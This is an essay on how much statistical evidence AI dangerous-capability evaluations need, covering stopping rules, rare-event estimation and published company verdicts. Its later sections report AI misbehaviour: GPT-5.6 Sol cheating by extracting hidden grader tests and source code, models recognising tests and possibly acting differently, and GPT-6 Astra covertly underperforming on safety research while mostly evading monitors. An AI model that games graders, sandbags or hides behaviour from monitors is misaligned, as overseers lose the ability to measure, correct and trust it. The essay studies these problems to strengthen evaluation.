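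In a simplified case with a flat prior, one task and no safeguard, 68 straight failures make the 97% interval narrower than 5 points. That interval runs from 0 to almost 5%, which is too wide to rule out a 1% rate. The safeguard requires 348 straight failures, which bring the top of the interval just below 1%. This happens to suit a tolerated rate of 1%, but the interval would be far too wide for a tolerated rate of 0.1%.

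Evaluators do not always need a narrow interval for a model's success rate to reach a verdict, and having one does not guarantee a verdict. Suppose a capability counts as present when the rate is above 5%. An interval from 3% to 7% is narrow but does not show whether the rate is above 5%. If a model succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, the interval is very wide, from about 44% to 97%, but all of it is above 5%. Evaluators who want to describe a model's abilities should test until the interval is narrow, but those who have to say "absent" or "present" should test until the evidence shows which side of the threshold the rate is on. If they use width instead, they can waste many trials or stop too soon.

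Statisticians may also question optstop's error rates. Pilditch appeals to the principle that Bayesian conclusions are valid whatever the stopping rule. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that a common version of this belief, which concerns a measure of evidence called the Bayes factor, holds only under specific conditions. Ramdas and colleagues add that problems are especially severe for priors that depend on the data. Optstop uses such a prior for individual questions, though not for the overall score, and Pilditch argues that the prior's influence vanishes as results accumulate. In one of his simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He stresses that optstop guarantees the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true rate.

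### Dependent trials, small task pools and changing models

Most of these calculations assume that each trial is independent evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs each of ten hacking tasks four times. If every run fails, Wald's test would return "absent" at the 31st. But if the model either always solves a task or never does, as Luettgau and colleagues found for most tasks in their agent tests, the repeats add almost nothing. Those 31 runs then provide about as much evidence as eight trials, and the likelihood ratio is about 0.47, well above the 1/19 needed for a verdict of "absent". Using all ten tasks lowers it only to 0.39. A model that could solve 10% of all such tasks would have a 35% chance of failing all ten, and running them again would not reveal its ability. The evaluator needs more tasks, and tasks that involve realistic attacks can be slow and expensive to write.

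If a pool mixes different kinds of task, the evaluator may also be able to rule out a high average success rate quickly while knowing little about any one kind. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compares a single guarantee for the average with a separate guarantee for each group of tasks. In a simple case with equal groups, the number of trials needed for separate guarantees grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. With ten kinds of attack, an evaluator who is worried that a model might be good at just one of them needs roughly ten times as much testing.

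Long agent runs make sequential testing awkward even when the tasks are good. If each attempt takes ten hours and the evaluator waits for each result before starting the next, 31 attempts take almost 13 days. Running them in batches is faster, but the evaluator may pay for attempts that turn out to be unnecessary.

Evaluators can also save money by ending individual runs that look likely to fail. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test for this. On a set of maths problems, the test detected failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for other methods. That result allowed a false alarm rate of 30%. In a search for rare successes, a false alarm could end the one run that would have shown the danger, so a safety evaluator would need a much lower rate and would save less.

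The model or its tools may also change during the test. Suppose a model fails 30 times, the evaluator then gives it better tools, and it succeeds in two of the next three attempts. All 33 trials combined give a ratio of 5.2, not enough for a verdict. The three new trials alone give a ratio of 91, well above the boundary for "present". The old failures are evidence about a weaker system, so the evaluator should start again. But starting again whenever it is convenient creates new chances for error. Zhou and colleagues solve this by having the gambler divide the original $1 among bets that start at different times. A late improvement can then show up despite the earlier failures, and the overall error limit still holds.

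If the developer updates the model behind the same name, an evaluator may not notice. Pilditch warns that such drift can invalidate optstop's decisions. He also recommends shuffling the questions, since a test that starts with the hardest ones could end before the model reaches any it can answer.

### Rates too rare to sample

Some failures would matter even if they occurred once in a million uses, because a popular model may be used many millions of times. Ruling out a one-in-a-million rate by ordinary testing takes about three million trials without a failure, and no stopping rule makes that number small. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates indirectly.

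In importance sampling, the evaluator makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. For example, the evaluator could alter a model so that half its answers are harmful. If each of those harmful answers is 500,000 times less likely to come from the original model, the original rate is 0.5/500,000, or one in a million. Multilevel splitting breaks the rare event into more common steps. The evaluator starts with many random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to causing the event, makes variations of them, and again keeps the closest tenth. If the event appears after six rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1^6, also one in a million.

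In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu compare several of these methods. They apply splitting to a model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, because small changes are easier to make there than in words. They also test an earlier method that divides activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns a thousand samples into a million artificial ones. This method treats the parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Methods that search through actual text often find no examples and estimate a rate of zero.

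To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu need a score for how bad each error is. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, their penalty is:

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

α sets how much more the score penalizes guessing too low than guessing too high. At α = 1.5, it penalizes the two errors about equally, and at higher values it penalizes underestimates more. At α = 2, an estimate ten times too low receives almost five times the penalty of one ten times too high. A small constant, ε, keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. An earlier score gave zero estimates an infinite penalty, so researchers had to adjust them first, using true rates that a real evaluator would not know.

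Splitting is usually the better method when overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, because it is less biased. If underestimates are much worse, the recombination method can be better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a catastrophic capability is absent might reasonably prefer recombination, provided its overestimates are not so large that the evaluator can never clear a model.

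Neither method is ready for that job. Parulekar and Liu tested them on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The rare event in their tests was the model choosing one particular word or word fragment next. They could check the estimates only because earlier researchers had run about four billion random inputs through each model. A hacking attempt involves thousands of such choices, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random.

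## How much evidence published verdicts rest on

A minimum standard of evidence would change little if published verdicts already met it. In a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims that went with them. Their test treats a verdict of "absent" as a claim that the evaluator has to prove. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least the tolerated rate, p0, and may reject that assumption only if a model at p0 would rarely score as low as the tested model did.

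The word "implied" matters because companies rarely state a tolerated rate, so a developer could reply that it never promised one as low as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi inferred. Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations, but anyone can do a similar check without choosing a threshold, by calculating the highest success rate consistent with a published result.

### What the published counts can rule out

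Some of the most important tests contain very few challenges. Anthropic called its network attack challenges key indicators of catastrophic hacking risk. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved none of four such challenges. Claude Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones, and Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities.

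In a longer test, AISI had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts.

In biology and chemistry, the sample is often a group of people. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapons planning, none of the eight to ten people using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a workable plan, and Anthropic judged the model below the threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Experts had scored the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. None of the three chemistry experts gave it a 4.

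The table applies the upper confidence bound from earlier sections to these results.

| Result | Count | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 solves a network challenge | 0 of 4 | 53% |
| Opus 4 solves a medium network challenge | 1 of 3 | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 completes the simulated attack | 2 of 10 | 51% |
| A participant with Sonnet 4 writes a workable plan | 0 of 8 to 10 | 26–31% |
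| A chemistry expert gives Mythos 5.1 the top score | 0 of 3 | 63% |

These bounds treat the challenges and people as random samples of similar ones, a generous assumption because the evaluators chose them. Even so, none of the results can rule out a rate of 25%. If a standard were applied to each test separately, the verdict in all these cases would therefore change from "absent" to "insufficient evidence", unless the standard allowed very high success rates.

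The same small tests can easily support a verdict of "present". If the tolerated success rate for the simulated attack were 1%, GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts would be enough, because a model with a 1% success rate would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least twice.

Tests made up of short questions provide much more evidence. Kaur audited eight sets of test prompts and found them large enough for common kinds of harmful output but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, well above the 299 clean trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. But a model's refusal of 520 harmful requests is little evidence about whether it could help someone build a weapon once its safeguards are removed.

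### The laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and gave them all four hours of training in how to use AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

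The participants worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used harmless materials to model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received no protocols and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

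Hong and colleagues correctly report no significant difference, but their result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6 times. The verdict it supports depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. If an evaluator had decided in advance that the smallest worrying increase was fivefold, the trial would support a verdict of "absent", because the whole interval lies below five. If the threshold were a doubling, the verdict would be "insufficient evidence".

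The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The internet group succeeded 6.6% of the time. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

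The next table shows roughly how many people are needed in each group to rule out different uplifts at 95% confidence, assuming that 6.6% of people succeed without AI and that AI in fact makes no difference.

| Uplift to rule out | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 70 | 120 |
| 2.8 times | 170 | 290 |
| 2 times | 370 | 640 |

The trial was therefore about the right size to rule out a fivefold increase, but it would have needed almost five times as many people to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling. If AI does help a little, with a true uplift of 1.4 times, that would take far more people, about 1,200 per group at 80% power. Recruiting that many novices for eight weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive, and the models would be out of date before anyone had analysed the results.

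Vaccaro and colleagues think earlier uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also had too few participants, and some lacked necessary control groups. They suggest using data from trials of older models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new human trials mainly as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. This would save money, but the laboratory trial is a reason for caution, because its models had done very well on biology benchmarks and that success did not carry over to the main result.

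The trial's other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks using partial pooling, the method behind HiBayES. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one. Still, the data as a whole point to a modest benefit for novices, and someone who read only the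 main result might conclude there was none.

### Reports that do not explain their verdicts

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies publish test results and a conclusion that the model is safe, but usually do not explain how the results support the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Stein-Perlman thinks these results look more like evidence that o3 could already do so. OpenAI also said that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. One of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would indicate danger.

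He found the same problem at the other two companies he examined. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its verdict depended on. When assessing Sonnet 3.7, it had said that a set of biology questions had become too easy to rule anything out. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the threshold on that set without mentioning the earlier warning.

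The number of attempts allowed per task can also change a result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. An evaluator could run the single-attempt test thousands of times, get a very narrow confidence interval, and still badly underestimate what a persistent user could do.

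*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve how developers report the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. It sets out a reporting standard, written after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits. A developer that follows the standard states which results would rule a capability in or out, how many questions and runs the test had, how uncertain the score is, and how it elicited the model's abilities. The developer also compares the score with human performance, or explains why it can't. It states what evidence would have changed its verdict (the "falsification" conditions) and whether it registered those conditions in advance.

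*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, and all three came out before the standard did. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude 4, and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete falsification conditions.

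The missing details could change how a reader interprets a score. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an easier version of a virology test, with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. When the test's designers had both models pick out every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which suggests progress that OpenAI's scores did not show. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

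McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM standard to grade the quality of reporting, so a high score would not show that a verdict was right. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a test with only four trials, but readers would then know how few there were.

### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 explains more than the 2025 reports did. It includes the scoring guide the experts used and each expert's rating. On an RNA modelling and design task, it compares the model with 57 people from the top of the relevant job market. For automated research, Anthropic gives two reasons for its "no". It had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior ones. These reasons come close to falsification conditions, because a reader can tell what kind of evidence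 would have counted against the verdict.

OpenAI has also become more careful in its wording. A month after its "cannot rule out" announcement about Astra, it added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The warning is about alignment tests, but it applies equally to capability tests.

The evidence is often thin. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside analysis, agrees that the model probably cannot replace top weapons specialists, but objects that the verdict depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Even if nine experts had withheld the top score, up to 28% of similar experts might have given it. The analysis also estimates that the people in the RNA comparison had two to ten times the model's resources. It criticises Anthropic for not reporting an outside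 check of its chemical and biological verdict.

Verdicts also depend on earlier verdicts. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that the previous model, Mythos 5, was below the same threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Biology experts who had tested both models then rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5. Their rating is good evidence that Mythos 5.1 is not much more dangerous, but it can't make the verdict on Mythos 5.1 any clearer than the verdict on Mythos 5.

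Anthropic's change to the threshold in its virus protocol trial has also affected how results are judged since Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average of 4.3 critical errors for people using the model. That would have been a warning sign under the old threshold of 4.5, but not under the new one of 1.8.

### Whether many weak tests add up

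Developers can reply that no verdict rests on a single test. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested on expert ratings, a team exercise, automated tests and attempts by its own science fellows to design a weapon. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh such evidence as a whole instead of following fixed rules. They ask companies only to publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and they would let companies revise that set later.

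The reply is partly right. Experts who spend hours with a model learn things that a count of successes leaves out. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 saw it get quantities wrong by a factor of ten and present guesses about doses as facts. They also noticed that users with expertise were more likely to catch these errors. These observations explain why the model might fail a novice, and they are better evidence than the bare fact that three chemists withheld the top score.

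A few tests can also provide a lot of evidence if they separate dangerous models from safe ones sharply. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it draws out none, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, and three independent failures cut them by a factor of 729. If the procedure works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures cut the odds by a factor of only about eight. A developer that relies on a few tests therefore has to show that they separate dangerous models from safe ones sharply.

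Combining evidence can also count against a verdict of "absent". In the laboratory trial, the main result alone suggested that AI slightly reduced success. Pooling all five tasks gave an estimated 1.42-fold increase, with an upper limit of 2.62. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed too. In the team exercise, biologists without specialist knowledge used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of plant disease specialists. With only five teams, this is weak evidence that the model can stand in for a specialist, but it counts against the verdict. One of the three chemists gave the model a score of 0, while the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. An evaluator who relies on the evidence as a whole has to explain how much weight they gave each of these results.

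The reply also assumes that the tests can fail independently. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of failing each of five tests, while a safe model always fails. If the tests are independent, five failures cut the odds of danger by a factor of 32. But if there is a 10% chance that the evaluator's tools are so poor that even a dangerous model would fail every test, the same five failures cut the odds by a factor of only about eight, and more tests with those tools could never cut them by more than a factor of ten. Kaur makes a similar point about a model that recognises it is being tested and adopts one strategy throughout. All its answers then depend on that strategy, so the evaluator can't count them as separate pieces of evidence.

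## When more test runs do not help

If all of an evaluator's tests share a flaw, running them again only gives a more precise wrong answer. In 2026 several evaluators held back part of their results because of such flaws. They had run out of hard tasks, caught the model cheating, or suspected that the model had detected that it was being tested.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the model on every task and fit a curve to the results:

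p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published measurements, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR therefore gave a lower bound on the model's capability but no upper bound.

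The problem was a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take an expert eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None took longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

METR runs each task about six times, but extra runs add little. When it tested GPT-5 on tasks near that model's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a stronger model behaves the same way on the 31 long tasks and succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. Six runs of each task, 186 in total, would give only about as much information as one run on each of 43 different tasks. Even unlimited runs of the 31 tasks would give less information than one run on each of 47 different tasks.

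The curve is also so shallow that models with very different horizons get similar results. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope (β) of about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 46% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon on 56%. An evaluator using only 16-hour tasks would need about 250 different ones to tell the two models apart with a 5% chance of error either way.

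With so few long tasks, the results depend heavily on how the evaluator analyses the data. In March 2026 a METR researcher reworked the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was then about 12 hours. Leaving out the public tasks lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered it by up to 35%.

In one check, the researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this was better than its real performance. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which stretched it at the long end. Most of these alternatives still fell within METR's published interval, but only because the interval was very wide, often a factor of two in each direction.

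METR had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos 5 in June, when it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper limit (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without harder tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

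### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR published the missing measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the update, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months.

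The gap in May was temporary, but METR needed six months and a set of longer tasks to fill it. Rerunning the old tasks would not have filled it, no matter how many times METR ran them. An evaluator who withholds a measurement because the existing tasks are too short can say exactly what is needed to make it.

The new figures have their own weakness because most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. METR's researcher found in March that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The errors partly cancel out over many tasks if they are independent, but not if the people making the estimates all tend to err in the same direction. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a shared error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a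 factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The errors could make the models' horizons look either too long or too short. METR's researcher thought that the longest tasks were probably shorter than recorded, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the researcher thought the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. But ErnestScribbler points out that METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for those who tried and failed makes the tasks look harder and raises the horizons by 28–47%.

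The trend is much more certain than the individual horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all models equally does not alter how fast they improve. That helps forecasters, but an evaluator applying a capability threshold needs to know the level a model has reached.

Human working time may also be an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. He found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

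The most important doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that software can check. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do worse on the tasks its employees give them. He also cites the writer Ramez Naam, who found from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

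METR's new collection includes a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough. But the models are improving here too. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

### Cheating in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

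More tasks would not have solved METR's problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which was that the model cheated. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic tools. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

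METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it counts these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempt discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The three estimates range from about a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement.

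A model that steals the answer has not solved the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly if it had found nothing to steal, which may be wrong. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It also biases the result if a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do.

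Extra runs cannot settle how often a model that cheats would have succeeded honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed honestly, 50 fail and 20 involve cheating. Without cheating, its success rate would have been between 30% (if all 20 had failed) and 50% (if all 20 had succeeded). With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, the range is still 30% to 50%. The evaluator can narrow the range only by fixing the flaws the model exploited, or by rewording the instructions so that the model cheats less, and then running those tasks again. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

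### Was METR right to reach a verdict anyway?

METR did not have a measurement it trusted, but it still gave a verdict. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

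OpenAI's framework describes the threshold as fully automated AI research, which is a very high bar. One sign would be a company producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Even a model that could often complete a well-specified software task of several weeks might fall short, because research also involves choosing which problems to work on and judging unclear results. METR therefore needed only to rule out a huge jump over earlier models, which should also have appeared in other benchmarks. It could do this without knowing whether the horizon was 11 hours or 71.

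Both reasons have weaknesses, though. The scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing, and METR does not explain how OpenAI dealt with cheating on those benchmarks. If the model also cheated on them, those scores might be wrong for the same reason as METR's own.

The trend is an awkward argument for this particular threshold, because a model that automates AI research would speed up progress and break the trend the evaluator relies on. There is evidence that the trend had already changed. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from about 1.3 to three times. Someone who projected the old trend from October 2025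 to June 2026 would have been about eight months behind. METR's error was probably smaller, since it had tested newer models in the meantime.

The same finding suggests that the verdict was correct. If progress at a leading company in the autumn was about twice as fast as before, and at most about three times as fast, an OpenAI model from June is unlikely to have supported a fivefold speed-up. METR's inference was reasonable because the threshold was so far away. If a model slightly better than its predecessors could have reached the threshold, the same two reasons would have supported only "insufficient evidence".

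### When reasonable analyses disagree

The GPT-5.6 Sol case suggests that evaluators should analyse their results in every way a competent critic could defend, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, they should not present any single figure as the measurement, and they should withhold the verdict unless other evidence supports it.

Whether differences between the estimates prevent a verdict depends mostly on where the threshold is. Suppose a company required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above four hours. All three ways of counting put GPT-5.6 Sol above that, so the evaluator could say "present" without deciding how to treat cheating. If the threshold were 50 hours, counting cheating as failure would give "absent", discarding it would give no verdict, and counting it as success would give "present". The evaluator would have to withhold the verdict, however narrow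 each interval was.

An evaluator who follows this rule might never reach a verdict, because a clever critic can always think of another analysis. A developer could exploit that to avoid a verdict of "present", or could leave out an inconvenient analysis to get a verdict of "absent". The best protection is for the evaluator to list the acceptable analyses and decide how to count cheating before seeing the results.

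Evaluators can also check some analyses against data. METR's researcher hid a group of related tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and used it to predict the hidden results. A version that gave every model the same slope predicted them best. Fithian also compared methods by how well they predicted results they had not used. A critic has a weak case for preferring a curve that predicts badly, and the evaluator can leave that curve out.

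More test runs cannot decide how to count cheating, because that depends on which ability the threshold covers. A model that breaks into the grader's hidden files has shown some of the ability to hack into computer systems, but the break-in is no sign that it can do scientific research. A more precisely written threshold would prevent some of these disputes.

METR published all three numbers along with its reasons for distrusting them, which was much more useful than publishing nothing. Readers can see that the model might be far more capable than the standard figure indicates and apply their own threshold.

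### Models that suspect a test

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or pursue goals of their own. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, shortly before the launch. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no new signs of seriously misaligned behaviour. But the model often said it thought it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, and that these would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment.

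A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, so a clean result from Apollo's tests was weak evidence of how the model would act in normal use. Apollo could have reported that it found nothing alarming, but many readers would have taken that as a pass.

Suppose a misaligned model never behaves badly when it recognises a test, but does so in 10% of other situations. If it never recognises a test, 29 scenarios give the evaluator a 95% chance of seeing bad behaviour at least once. If it recognises 96% of tests, the evaluator needs 748 scenarios for the same chance, and if it recognises every test, no number of scenarios is enough.

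Models may really recognise tests that often. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model might mention this possibility without being sure of it, and then behave as it otherwise would. But a model could also suspect a test without mentioning it, so an evaluator can't assume that the other 4% of cases show its natural behaviour.

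Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem for tests of ability. A model that writes a working attack program has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, awareness matters only if the model had some reason to hold back. A dangerous capability evaluation can therefore support a verdict that the capability is present even when the model is fully aware of the test, and awareness alone is not a reason to reject a verdict that the capability is absent.

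A model's awareness that it is being tested can still distort its ability scores in either direction. A model that knows software will grade its work can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the grader. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. A model that knows a high score will lead to restrictions might try to score lower. To argue that a model was doing its best, the evaluator usually needs evidence about its behaviour, which is the kind of evidence that awareness weakens most.

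METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring because the model misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed, so OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR might be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary tests before release can't rule this out, and that checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

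### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is the clearest case in which extra runs are useless. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 20% of the time but deliberately fails 19 of every 20 attempts in which it would have succeeded. Its observed success rate is 1%. Running 10,000 attempts would give a very narrow interval around 1%, which would still exclude the 20% the model could achieve if it tried.

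OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI called it capabilities research. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it could arguably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring.

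OpenAI's result shows that evaluators can't assume a model is trying its best, especially on work it might object to, such as helping to make a weapon. But these were not dangerous capability tests, and a fall from 16% to 10% would rarely change a verdict.

OpenAI found the gap by giving the model equivalent tasks under two descriptions. Other evaluators can do the same, and a large gap is a good reason to withhold an "absent" verdict. Finding no gap is less informative, since a model that holds back equally under both descriptions produces none. Some tasks are also hard to describe in a harmless way. A request to improve a dangerous virus, for example, looks dangerous however the evaluator words it.

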